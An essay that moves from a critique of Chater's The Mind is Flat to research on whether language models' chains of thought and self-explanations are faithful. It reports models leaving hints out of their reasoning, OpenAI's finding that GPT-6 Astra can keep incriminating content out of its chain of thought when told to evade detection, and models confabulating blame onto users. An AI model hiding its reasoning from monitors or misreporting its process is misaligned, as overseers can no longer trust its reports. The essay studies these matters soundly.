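The idea comes from a 1962 experiment by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer. *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat*, a review on Collins's blog, summarises the version in Chater's book. People received either adrenaline or a placebo and then waited with an actor, who either threw paper aeroplanes about or got angry over a questionnaire. Those given adrenaline became more cheerful with the first actor and more irritated with the second than those given the placebo. But *Schachter and Singer 1962* (2019), a critique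 from Replication Index, concludes that the theory behind the experiment never had empirical support.

Chater also uses *Some Evidence for Heightened Sexual Attraction Under Conditions of High Anxiety* (Dutton and Aron, 1974). An attractive woman stopped men who had crossed either a frightening suspension bridge or a sturdier one. She asked them to write a short story about a picture, and offered her phone number in case they wanted to talk further. Of the men who took it, nine of 18 from the suspension bridge called her, compared with two of 16 from the sturdier bridge. The men from the suspension bridge also put more sexual content in their stories. When the interviewer was a man, the bridges made no significant difference. Chater argues that the suspension bridge made the men's hearts race, and they mistook this for attraction to the woman.

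The phone-call finding depends on 11 calls. Penn State's *Real-Life Extension of Schachter and Singer (1962)* describes the bridge as a quasi-independent variable, which implies that the researchers did not decide who crossed which bridge. Men who choose a frightening bridge may also be bolder about calling strangers. Kenrick (1979) reports four studies in which unpleasant circumstances did not make people more attracted to someone, and in which participants correctly blamed the experiment for how they felt. Szczucka reanalysed the original results and found that they did not support the conclusion that strong arousal is enough to increase attraction.

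Chater describes another experiment, by Daniel Oppenheimer, in which people liked luxury cars less when they saw them in bad photocopies. The effect largely disappeared if the experimenter first apologised for the photocopier. People seem to have felt slightly uncomfortable looking at the picture and taken this as a sign that they didn't like the car. If so, they mistook the source of the feeling, as the men on the bridge supposedly did. But once they knew about the photocopier, they could discount the feeling and still rate the car, so they presumably had some other basis for their rating.

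### Preferences made to order

If people have no stored preferences, they have to make them up when asked, and their answers should change with the question. Chater cites the choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended choices and opinions that were not theirs. He also cites work by the psychologist Eldar Shafir, who asked people to decide a custody case between an average parent and one with strong advantages and strong drawbacks. Of the people asked which parent should have custody, 64% chose the second parent, as did 55% of a different group asked which parent should be refused custody. If the question had made no difference, the two figures would have added up to about 100%, not 119%.

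This would be good evidence for Chater, but Collins points out that Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories, did not reproduce Shafir's result. The book also describes an experiment in which half the people taking an online survey of political attitudes saw a small American flag in the corner of the screen. Their attitudes shifted, and the shift was apparently still there eight months later. The first Many Labs project, published in 2014, four years before Chater's book, found no effect of the flag, and Collins thinks Chater should have mentioned this failed replication.

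The evidence about risk is stronger. People are more willing to gamble when an experimenter describes the same outcomes as losses rather than gains. Chater infers that there are no risk preferences to measure. Collins accepts that people's choices vary, but doubts that they vary enough to show that people have no underlying preferences. After all, the reading on a bathroom scale changes when a man leans on the sink, but he still has a weight.

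Chater could answer that everyone knows which of those readings to ignore, but nobody can say whether the gain or the loss version reveals how much risk a person really wants. That is a fair objection to the idea that a single number describes a person's attitude to risk. But a person may have no such number and still have a lasting dislike of losing money, which would explain why the wording matters.

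### Precedents in place of principles

People are also fairly consistent, and Chater has to explain this without beliefs and desires. He compares a person to a judge who decides each case by looking back at earlier ones. Each thought leaves a trace in memory, and the next thought draws on the traces that seem most relevant. Someone who has often described herself as careful with money will tend to choose and speak in ways that fit that description, much as Tolstoy tried to keep Anna in character.

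Chater's main example is chess. In a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, players looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Other researchers have confirmed the large advantage for real positions, but found that masters keep a small one for random positions. Chater concludes that masters play well because they remember a large stock of positions. If they used principles, he argues, they could state them, and the people who built the first chess programs could have asked masters for them.

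This argument is weaker than the experiment. People follow the grammar of their language without being able to state it, so a chess player may likewise have principles she can't state. Chater's interviewer, Jim Rutt, also objected that after about seven games he could always beat a war game with far more possible moves than chess, which he could hardly have done by matching positions. Chater largely agreed. He said that people see what kind of situation they are in and recall what worked in similar ones. He didn't mind if Rutt called such patterns principles, but he rejects the idea that players have a complete and consistent theory of the game.

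### What a report of reasoning would be

On Chater's view, a person who explains her reasoning is improvising another thought. When the friend asks about the flat, the woman recalls some earlier thoughts, such as her pleasure in the kitchen and something she said to her mother on the phone. She then produces a sentence that fits them, "I chose it for the light." That sentence becomes a precedent too, and she may look for a bright flat next time because she remembers saying it.

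Chater thinks that people can do real harm by treating such sentences as discoveries. He tells how the philosopher Bertrand Russell realised on a bicycle ride that he no longer loved his wife, and believed this revealed his true feelings. Chater thinks it was a passing interpretation, and that Russell might have reached a different one on another day. For the same reason, he thinks that psychotherapy can help people build a more coherent view of their lives, but can't uncover hidden motives.

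His view is more compatible with accurate reports than his language suggests. He says that people are conscious of the result of each step of thought but never of its inner workings, and that these results leave traces in memory. Someone who does a sum in her head could therefore correctly remember the intermediate results, much as Ericsson and Simon hold. Her report would be a new thought that accurately describes earlier ones.

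Claims about causes can also be true. Chater relies on the split-brain patient P.S., whose explanation for choosing the shovel counts as an invention only because something else caused his choice. So there was a fact about the cause, and P.S. got it wrong. Likewise, if the woman would have refused the flat had it been dark, she is right that the light made the difference. Chater can deny only that it did so through a desire for light that was already in her mind.

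### Whether stored memories are a kind of depth

Critics have asked whether a mind full of precedents is really flat. In a review also titled *The Mind Is Flat*, the Cambridge psychologist Bekinschtein (2018) suggests that desires are themselves memories that change over time. He agrees that people improvise, but he argues that something must make one person's improvisations follow a consistent pattern, and he sees no reason not to call it a desire.

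In Nautilus' *Many of Our Beliefs Are Unconscious* (2018), the cognitive scientist Jim Davies makes a similar point with Chater's own experiment. If someone naming foods comes up with eggplant after two minutes, something already in her memory must have let her produce the word. Davies calls this an unconscious belief that eggplant is a food. He also describes an experiment in which people said that a ball leaving a spiral tube would keep curving, but moved their hands to the right place to catch it, so something other than their stated belief guided their hands.

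Chater replies in the Nautilus interview that although unconscious brain activity produces all conscious thought, it resembles thought no more than the working of the liver does. He objects to comparing the mind to an iceberg because the part of an iceberg under the water is made of the same ice as the tip. He also thinks that general knowledge may consist of particular experiences, though he does not claim that psychologists have settled this. For example, someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France has met the fact many times and forgotten when.

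Chater may be right about how memory works, but his critics could still keep the word "belief". Before anyone asks her to name the capital of France, a person may already be disposed to answer "Paris", to buy a ticket there if she wants to see the capital, and to correct a child who says Lyon. Many philosophers would say that having such dispositions is all it takes to have a belief. If Chater means only that no sentence about Paris is stored in her brain, he is denying much less than he appears to when he compares beliefs to evil spirits.

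The 2025 housing experiments pose a problem for the stronger claim, because the deciders' fitted weights matched their own reports quite well. Chater could say that the deciders improvised their first few choices and then followed these as precedents. An experimenter could test this by arranging the early pairs so that some people kept choosing bright homes, and then checking whether they gave more weight to light in later pairs. But even if they did, a preference that someone made up at the third choice and followed until the hundredth would still have guided most of her choices.

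Collins raises a different problem, which is that identical twins resemble each other in their attitudes to risk, their patience and their politics, even when they have grown up apart. Such twins have the same genes but different precedents, so memories of past thoughts can't fully explain the resemblance. Collins complains that Chater claims there are no hidden depths but made little effort to look for any. Chater could answer that a gene might affect how strongly someone's heart races at a risk without giving her a hidden opinion about risk. That would save his claim about beliefs, but it would mean that lasting differences between people come from somewhere below the surface.

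In *Out With Folk Psychology, In With What?*, Blackmore and Troscianko (2019) like Chater's attack on common-sense psychology but doubt what he puts in its place. They think he reintroduces the mental depths he denies when, towards the end of the book, he compares people to corals built up in layers, and thoughts to drops of water that deepen the channels they run through. They also point to one passage where he says that attention is interpretation, another where he says that there is no interpretation without attention, and a third where he says that conscious experience is only the output. And they object that he describes brains as interpreting things and playing tricks on "us" without saying who "we" are.

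### What else the brain is doing

The same reviewers question the claim that people can have only one thought at a time. Blackmore, a long-time meditator, tried to catch herself having two. While counting her steps on a moorland walk and wondering whether two thoughts were possible, she realised that "The Holly and the Ivy" had been running through her head, perhaps since she had passed a large holly tree minutes earlier. She admits that she may have been switching between thoughts too fast to notice, or may have imagined afterwards that the tune had been playing. Her evidence is also introspective, which limits its value in this dispute.

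Bekinschtein accepts that conscious thoughts come one after another, but he says the same research shows the brain handling sights, sounds, memories and signals from the body simultaneously. Davies gives the example of a driver, Pat, who is planning dinner as she comes to a red light. A car in the left lane is signalling a turn, so she takes the right lane. Working this out consciously would have meant thinking about the signal, the oncoming traffic and the likely delay, but she made a sensible choice without consciously thinking about any of them.

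Chater says that practice can build special machinery for a task, which is how a skilled typist can copy a text while holding a conversation. He also thinks that people overestimate how automatic driving is, because for most of a journey nothing happens. When Hal Pashler had people follow a simulated car and say whether a tone was high or low, they could not answer while braking and did so only afterwards. This is a striking limit for such an easy question, but the task required two responses at the same moment, so it doesn't show that Pat's brain was ignoring the indicator while she thought about dinner.

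Blackmore and Troscianko think that Chater's defence is circular. If someone does something without attending to it, he calls it automatic and doesn't count it as thought, so no example could show thought without attention. To avoid this, he would need to say in advance what the brain cannot do in the background. The experiment with foods and countries met this requirement, which makes it more convincing. Researchers could test Pat's case in the same way, by giving distracted drivers a situation that is new to them and takes several steps to work out.

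### Two claims that can come apart

Chater's slogan that the mind is flat combines the claim that people do no thinking outside awareness with the claim that they have no beliefs or desires for their thoughts to express. Either claim could be true without the other. A woman can want children for ten years without unconsciously pondering the matter all that time, so people could have lasting desires even if they do no unconscious thinking. Blackmore and Troscianko point out that people could also think outside awareness without having hidden motives, because several networks of neurons can be active at once.

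The evidence for the two claims also differs greatly in quality. The experiments on reading and on naming foods are fairly strong, but they concern how much a person can take in or search for at once. Someone who can't search for countries while naming foods still knows the countries. The experiments on desires and preferences include the bridge, the flag and the custody case, which other researchers have had the most trouble reproducing. Choice blindness is much better established, but participants who missed a swap could often still remember something of what they had first preferred.

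Carruthers, by contrast, believes that people make judgments and decisions, but always outside awareness. Scientific American headlined an interview with him *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, almost exactly the opposite of Chater's headline. Both think that people interpret themselves all the time, so an experiment showing this can't decide between their views. To support Carruthers, researchers would have to find a decision that was fixed before the person interpreted it and that she could then misinterpret. To support Chater, they would have to show that her behaviour wasn't settled until she interpreted it, and that a different interpretation would have changed what she did.

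### Chater on machines

Chater ended his 2018 book by arguing that people's great gift is finding patterns in unfamiliar material, such as a snarling face in a handbag, and that this ability was far beyond the artificial intelligence of the time. Collins was not persuaded, because image-recognition programs also detect things that aren't there. He asked why people call this imagination in a human and a mistake in a machine.

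In his conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was new, Chater contrasted people with language models mainly by how much data each needs. He estimated that a four-year-old has heard between 10 and 100 million words and paid no attention to most of them, whereas a language model needs vastly more text. He took this as a sign that people learn differently, piece by piece. He did not say whether a program that explains its own answers is improvising, as he thinks people do.

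## Whether a language model's explanation describes how it reached its answer

Chater did not say whether a language model that explains its own answers is making the explanation up. Researchers can test this more directly in a model than in people, because they can give it a question twice, changing one sentence the second time, and record the numbers it computes while answering.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes these through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. It uses the last layer's output to give every possible next token a probability, then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Developers set up this arithmetic by training the model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and then by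 rewarding the kinds of answers they want. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A "reasoning model" is one trained to write a long chain of thought.

### Before the answer and after it

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 45. If it first writes 315 and 450, it can add them to get 765. If someone changes the 315 to 415 before the model continues, it may well answer 865. But if the model answers immediately and explains how it got there only when asked afterward, the explanation cannot have helped produce the answer.

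A model's chain of thought is a little like a person thinking aloud, and an explanation it gives afterwards is like a person's answer to the question "why?" Ericsson and Simon trusted thinking aloud much more, because a person's thinking should take much the same course if she keeps quiet. That reason doesn't apply to models, because a model's calculation may change without the chain of thought, much as a person's may change without pen and paper. The chain of thought also need not describe anything the model was already doing. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that developers judge a chain of thought by the answer it leads to, which does not require it to describe the process accurately.

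The comparison with a person answering "why?" is also imperfect, because she may have forgotten her thoughts by the time someone asks, while a model's whole chain of thought is still in its context. The model can also use the activations it computed for the earlier text, so its explanation could in principle draw on more than the words, though this isn't guaranteed.

Faithfulness is how closely a model's stated reasoning matches what produced its answer. A chain of thought can leave out something that affected the answer, or include steps that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson found the same two kinds of error in people.

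In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them to look for steps the models didn't use. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the missing or altered steps. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the answers depended on the written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test for influences that a model's explanation leaves out. They planted hints in the model's instructions, such as an expert's opinion or sample questions whose correct answers followed a pattern. The hints systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. The test resembles the 1977 experiments but has a great advantage, because a model can answer the same question with and without the hint, while a student who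 heard the power saw during the film could not also watch it in silence.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

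Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions, using written hints that all pointed to wrong answers. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little to do with their size.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in this one, but the increase does not show that models became much more faithful within a year. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new study used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

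The definition matters a lot. For Young's main figures, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believed, then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
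|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It was in the question's answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained it without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

One method counts almost all the explanations as candid about the professor's opinion, while the other counts only about half. This is probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor but argue for the answer on other grounds, without indicating that his opinion mattered. Similarly, the woman who rented the bright flat could mention the low rent to her friend without admitting that she chose the flat because of it.

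The count of influenced answers is also approximate. Young treats every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint, but a model that is unsure between two options might switch after any change in the wording, and then there would be no influence to report. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this in the word-pair study by subtracting the students who would have said "Tide" anyway.

The text users see may be even less informative, because many products separate the chain of thought from the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its chain of thought in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither text in 11.8%. Young found a similar gap and interprets it as the models suppressing what they had recognised. The evidence doesn't show this, because the models were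 told to select an answer, not to explain it, so they could have left out the hint without concealing anything.

### Hints that arrive by another route

Programs built on language models now search a user's email or look things up before they answer, so something other than the question may influence the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on this in August 2026. In one scenario, a model had to advise on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees and was given information indicating that the user was liberal or conservative. This information came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as an email search. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as the emails themselves, from which the model would have to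 infer those views.

The researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to fit the answer to the user's politics. A mere mention of those politics did not count. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the material came from a tool than when the user supplied it in identical wording, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when the preference was implicit.

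To measure how often an influence would escape a reader, Gema and colleagues multiplied two quantities:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half a model's answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of all its answers follow the preference without the reasoning recording the decision. Some of these answers may have matched the preference by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by using only questions on which the model had stayed uncommitted without the extra material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference between the two routes.

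Nisbett and Wilson would have expected part of this pattern in people, who report an influence more readily when it is obvious. But acknowledging a hint is weak evidence of introspection, in people or in models, because the hint is in the text. Anyone who read the professor's opinion and saw the model switch to his answer could guess why. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Interpretability* that studies of chains of thought have not tested whether a faithful chain reflects knowledge that only the model has.

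### Whether leaving out a hint makes the reasoning false

A true explanation can be incomplete. If the woman took the flat for its light and its location but mentions only the light, what she says is still true. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. No short text could describe everything a model computes, so some omissions are unavoidable.

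Researchers ran other tests on chains of thought that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In another, they altered the model so that it "unlearned" a single reasoning step. Each time, they checked whether the model's answer changed. For some models, more than half of these chains of thought passed one of the tests. In those cases, the written reasoning had evidently affected the answer, or at least matched something in the model that did.

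They also found that a chain of thought can carry the effect of a hint without mentioning it. Suppose a model reads that a professor favours B, and then writes three arguments for B without mentioning the professor. The arguments may help lead it to answer B, although it would have written different ones without the hint. But a reader deciding whether to trust the arguments would want to know that the professor's opinion influenced them.

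Another of Zaman and Srivastava's results is less persuasive. They generated many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a given number would mention the hint. For one small model, when the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% with 16 attempts. They take the increase as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete, not unfaithful, but repetition alone can produce such an increase. If every attempt independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A user normally sees only one attempt, which would still leave out the hint 87% of the time. For two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

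The hint tests therefore show that a chain of thought can leave out factors that influenced the answer, though they can't show that it is made up.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model, and warned that its chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card, the technical report released with the model, described "a substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

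The findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Monitorability is not quite the same as faithfulness, because a text can reveal misconduct while leaving out much of how it came about. Greater control over written reasoning threatens both. Thinking aloud is appealing partly because people don't select what they say. The more a model can adjust its written reasoning to an instruction about what a reader should see, the less anyone can learn from the text alone.

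### A sum done one way and explained another

Anthropic's researchers have also compared the explanation a model gives after answering with the computation that produced the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The model used two routes at once. One estimated the total at roughly 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to establish that the total had to end in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

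When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The researchers traced the model's steps indirectly, by training a more readable substitute for parts of the model, using it to map which features affected which, and then testing the map by altering the original. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The map suggested that the model identified Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the feature for Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The map could still be wrong in its details if the substitute works differently from the original, but this result would be hard to explain if the map were wrong about the main step.

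The sum helps separate observation from inference because the model's real process differs from the one common sense suggests. The model gave the common-sense explanation, as would someone who knew how schools teach addition but had never examined the model's activations. In Nisbett and Wilson's terms, the model seems to have applied a causal theory to a case it didn't fit. Training could easily produce this mismatch, because the training texts contain many descriptions of carrying the 1 but none of what happens among a model's own activations.

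The example covers only one model and one kind of sum. "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a method, in which case the school method is a helpful reply. Ericsson and Simon warned that people, too, may answer loosely worded questions by describing a method. If the model had written out the carrying before it answered, the same explanation could have been largely correct. A person who adds 47 and 38 in her head and remembers carrying the 1 could also give that explanation correctly, because the step was one of her conscious thoughts.

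Models may also invent a story to explain a discrepancy. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered models' activations so that the models misreported what a user had asked for. Some of them explained the discrepancy by claiming that the user had made a mistake.

### Preferences a model learned from examples

In the addition case, the model's explanation of its own process was wrong. Plunkett and colleagues, including Adam Morris, looked for conditions in which models' explanations are accurate by adapting the human experiments on choosing homes.

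The researchers first gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 deciders, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each kind of option had five attributes, and a computer assigned each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The decider always took the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 50 choices by each decider, 5,000 in all. These examples never included the weights.

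Next they had the models make 50 new choices on behalf of each decider and calculated the weights that best explained those choices. These weights closely matched the intended ones, so the models had learned the preferences. Finally, in separate conversations, the models had to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. None of their choices appeared in those conversations, so the models could not look back at them.

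The weights the models reported correlated moderately with the weights they were using. Common sense cannot explain the correlation, since Macbeth was as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers asked the original models, which had not seen the examples, the same questions, the weights they reported were almost unrelated to the learned ones.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights more accurately. They showed the models the correct weights for half the deciders, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Accuracy rose considerably, and it also rose for 100 new deciders who had appeared in none of the examples, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For these, the models had to rely on whatever they already assumed about the character.

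| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used and weights intended | .84 | .87 |
| Weights used and original models' reports | .10 | −.01 |
| Weights used and reported, before training in reporting | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | .74 | .75 |
| New deciders, before training in reporting | .46 | .40 |
| New deciders, after training in reporting | .71 | .70 |

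Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with the people in the 2025 study, for whom they cite a correlation of about .80 at best. The figures are not quite equivalent, because the human figure averages separate correlations, one for each person, while the models' figure pools 500 attributes from 100 different kinds of choice. The people, unlike the models, were also not trained on examples of correct reports.

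The researchers acknowledge that a model's reports can be accurate without coming from introspection. Fine-tuning on the choices may also have taught the models to describe them. After training on fifty examples of Macbeth choosing condos, a model may become more likely both to pick low ceilings for him and to produce the sentence "Macbeth prefers low ceilings". Training would then cause both the choices and the report, and neither would depend on the other. The definition of observation used for people requires the decision process itself to cause the report.

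Using characters makes this alternative more plausible. A question about how Macbeth weighs ceiling height is partly a question about Macbeth, and a reader who had studied his fifty choices could answer it too. The original models were a poor comparison because they had seen none of those choices. A better test would give another model the fifty choices as ordinary text and ask it to estimate the weights. If it did as well as the fine-tuned model, privileged access would not be needed to explain the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

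The improvement with new deciders is harder to dismiss. Learned descriptions of the first 100 deciders can't explain it, because the extra training contained no information about Valjean's taste in cereal. But a model could use the same general idea of Valjean to choose his cereal and to describe his preferences. The training may have taught it to turn such ideas into suitable numbers rather than to examine how it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the benefit extends beyond weighing attributes to other processes, such as adding two numbers.

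Researchers could avoid some of these problems by changing a model's activations directly, so that the model has no examples from which to learn a description.

### Translating activations into words

Another approach is to have a separate program describe the activations. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which use two modified copies of a model. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it in English. The second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld report that the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the original activations.

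Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Their example is a description that makes two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first claim to find the right activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

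Anthropic's researchers also used evidence other than the score. In one test, the description of an activation in the middle of a rhyming couplet mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt the activation from both versions, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the state helped to determine the rhyme, but it comes from altering the state, not from how well the second copy rebuilt it from the description.

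The researchers also deleted claims from the descriptions to see which ones the second copy relied on. Deleting true claims did more harm than deleting false ones, but false claims on a related topic helped more than false claims on an unrelated one. Both tendencies were weak, and all the claims concerned the text the model had read, not its own processing. The researchers advise users to look for recurring themes and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest where people most want the tool, such as when they want to know whether a model believes it is being tested. An experimenter can show that a state inside the model changes when the test becomes more realistic, but that state might only represent how artificial the prompt looks.

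Šekrst and Geld compare the copy that writes the descriptions to the mindreading faculty in Carruthers's theory, because both interpret a state from limited evidence. The copy has even less evidence than that faculty, since it receives a single activation from one layer after the computation is over. Although it began as a copy of the model, it takes no part in producing the answer. It describes the model from the outside, though with unusually good evidence, so even a perfectly accurate description would not show that the model can report its own states.

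## Whether a language model can detect its own internal states

To test whether a model can report its own states, researchers have to ask it about them and decide which correct answers would count as introspection, because a model, like a person, can infer the truth about itself.

### A model's guess at its own temperature

The main definitions of machine introspection give different verdicts on a simple case, in which a model reports its own sampling temperature. Once a model has given every possible next token a score, the software running it turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours the highest scores:

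P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 0. The software picks the first token 98% of the time if T is 0.5, 88% if T is 1, and 73% if T is 2. High temperatures therefore make the text more surprising, and sometimes garbled. The user or developer sets T, and the software applies it only after the model has computed its scores, so the model has no direct access to it.

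Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love "hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection because their definition requires only that a report be accurate and causally linked to the internal state. Here, the temperature affected the report by affecting the sentence.

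"Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?" rejects Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do, so it was most likely imitating what human writers say about their work.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly say whether he has a fever, but he hasn't introspected. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation. Gemini fails this test because anyone who read its sentence could make the same guess.

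They also found the guesses unreliable. Four models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, no model judged the temperature of its own sentences better than other models did, and none did better than chance. A model could in principle be better at judging its own sentences. If the software picks a word to which the model gave a very low probability, that suggests a high temperature, and another model might have given the word a higher probability.

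*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives another definition, with four criteria. A report must be accurate and grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. It must also be internal, so the model can't have worked it out from its own earlier output. Finally, it must rest on a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model has registered something about its state and is not just putting the state into words. A model may fail this last criterion if an experimenter stimulates it to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" only because that word is now the most likely. Gemini's report of its temperature can be accurate and grounded, but it isn't internal.

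Gemini inferred its temperature from its behaviour, much as the man in Bem's example could infer from his daily walk that he likes walking.

### Predicting its own answers

Researchers can apply the observer comparison to machines by testing whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of the answers they would give, such as the second character. They trained other models on the same facts about the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did.

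The advantage was small and limited to short answers. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them, the kind of influence people missed in Nisbett and Wilson's studies. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its answer by simulating it, which would be hard to do for a long answer. People similarly answer "Do you think there will be a war?" by thinking about war. A model that does this can predict its answer in a way outsiders can't, but it need not be examining any of its own states.

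Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, also point out that a model may predict itself better than it predicts a different model simply because the two learned from different text. They therefore compared 21 open-weight models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. The direct way compares the probabilities it gives to two sentences:

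direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Researchers can measure a language model's preference between two sentences directly by comparing the log probabilities it assigns them. If it gives "The keys are here" a log probability of −12 and "The keys is here" one of −15, its direct preference for the first sentence is 3. Researchers can also ask the model which sentence is better English and compare the probabilities of its possible answers. If the model can observe its own probabilities, its answers should match its own direct preferences better than those of a very similar model.

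The models did well at grammar whether measured by their answers or by the probabilities they assigned, but the two measures agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's preferences, and a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than this similarity would predict. A test on predicting words gave the same result. Comparing nearly identical models is a severe test, because even perfect observation of its own probabilities would give a model only a slight advantage over a prediction based on the other model's. But if a model simply read off its probabilities, its answers should have agreed with them much more closely.

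These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, used concept injection to avoid relying on the model's behaviour at all. The experimenter puts a known pattern into the model's activations, so there is no question about what the correct report would be. The method has several steps:

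1. The experimenter asks the model to "Tell me about bread" and records its activations just before it answers.
2. He subtracts the average activations for many other words, which leaves a pattern associated with bread.
3. He tells the model that he may inject a thought into its network and asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. On some trials, he adds the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers it.

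The addition is simple arithmetic:

new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

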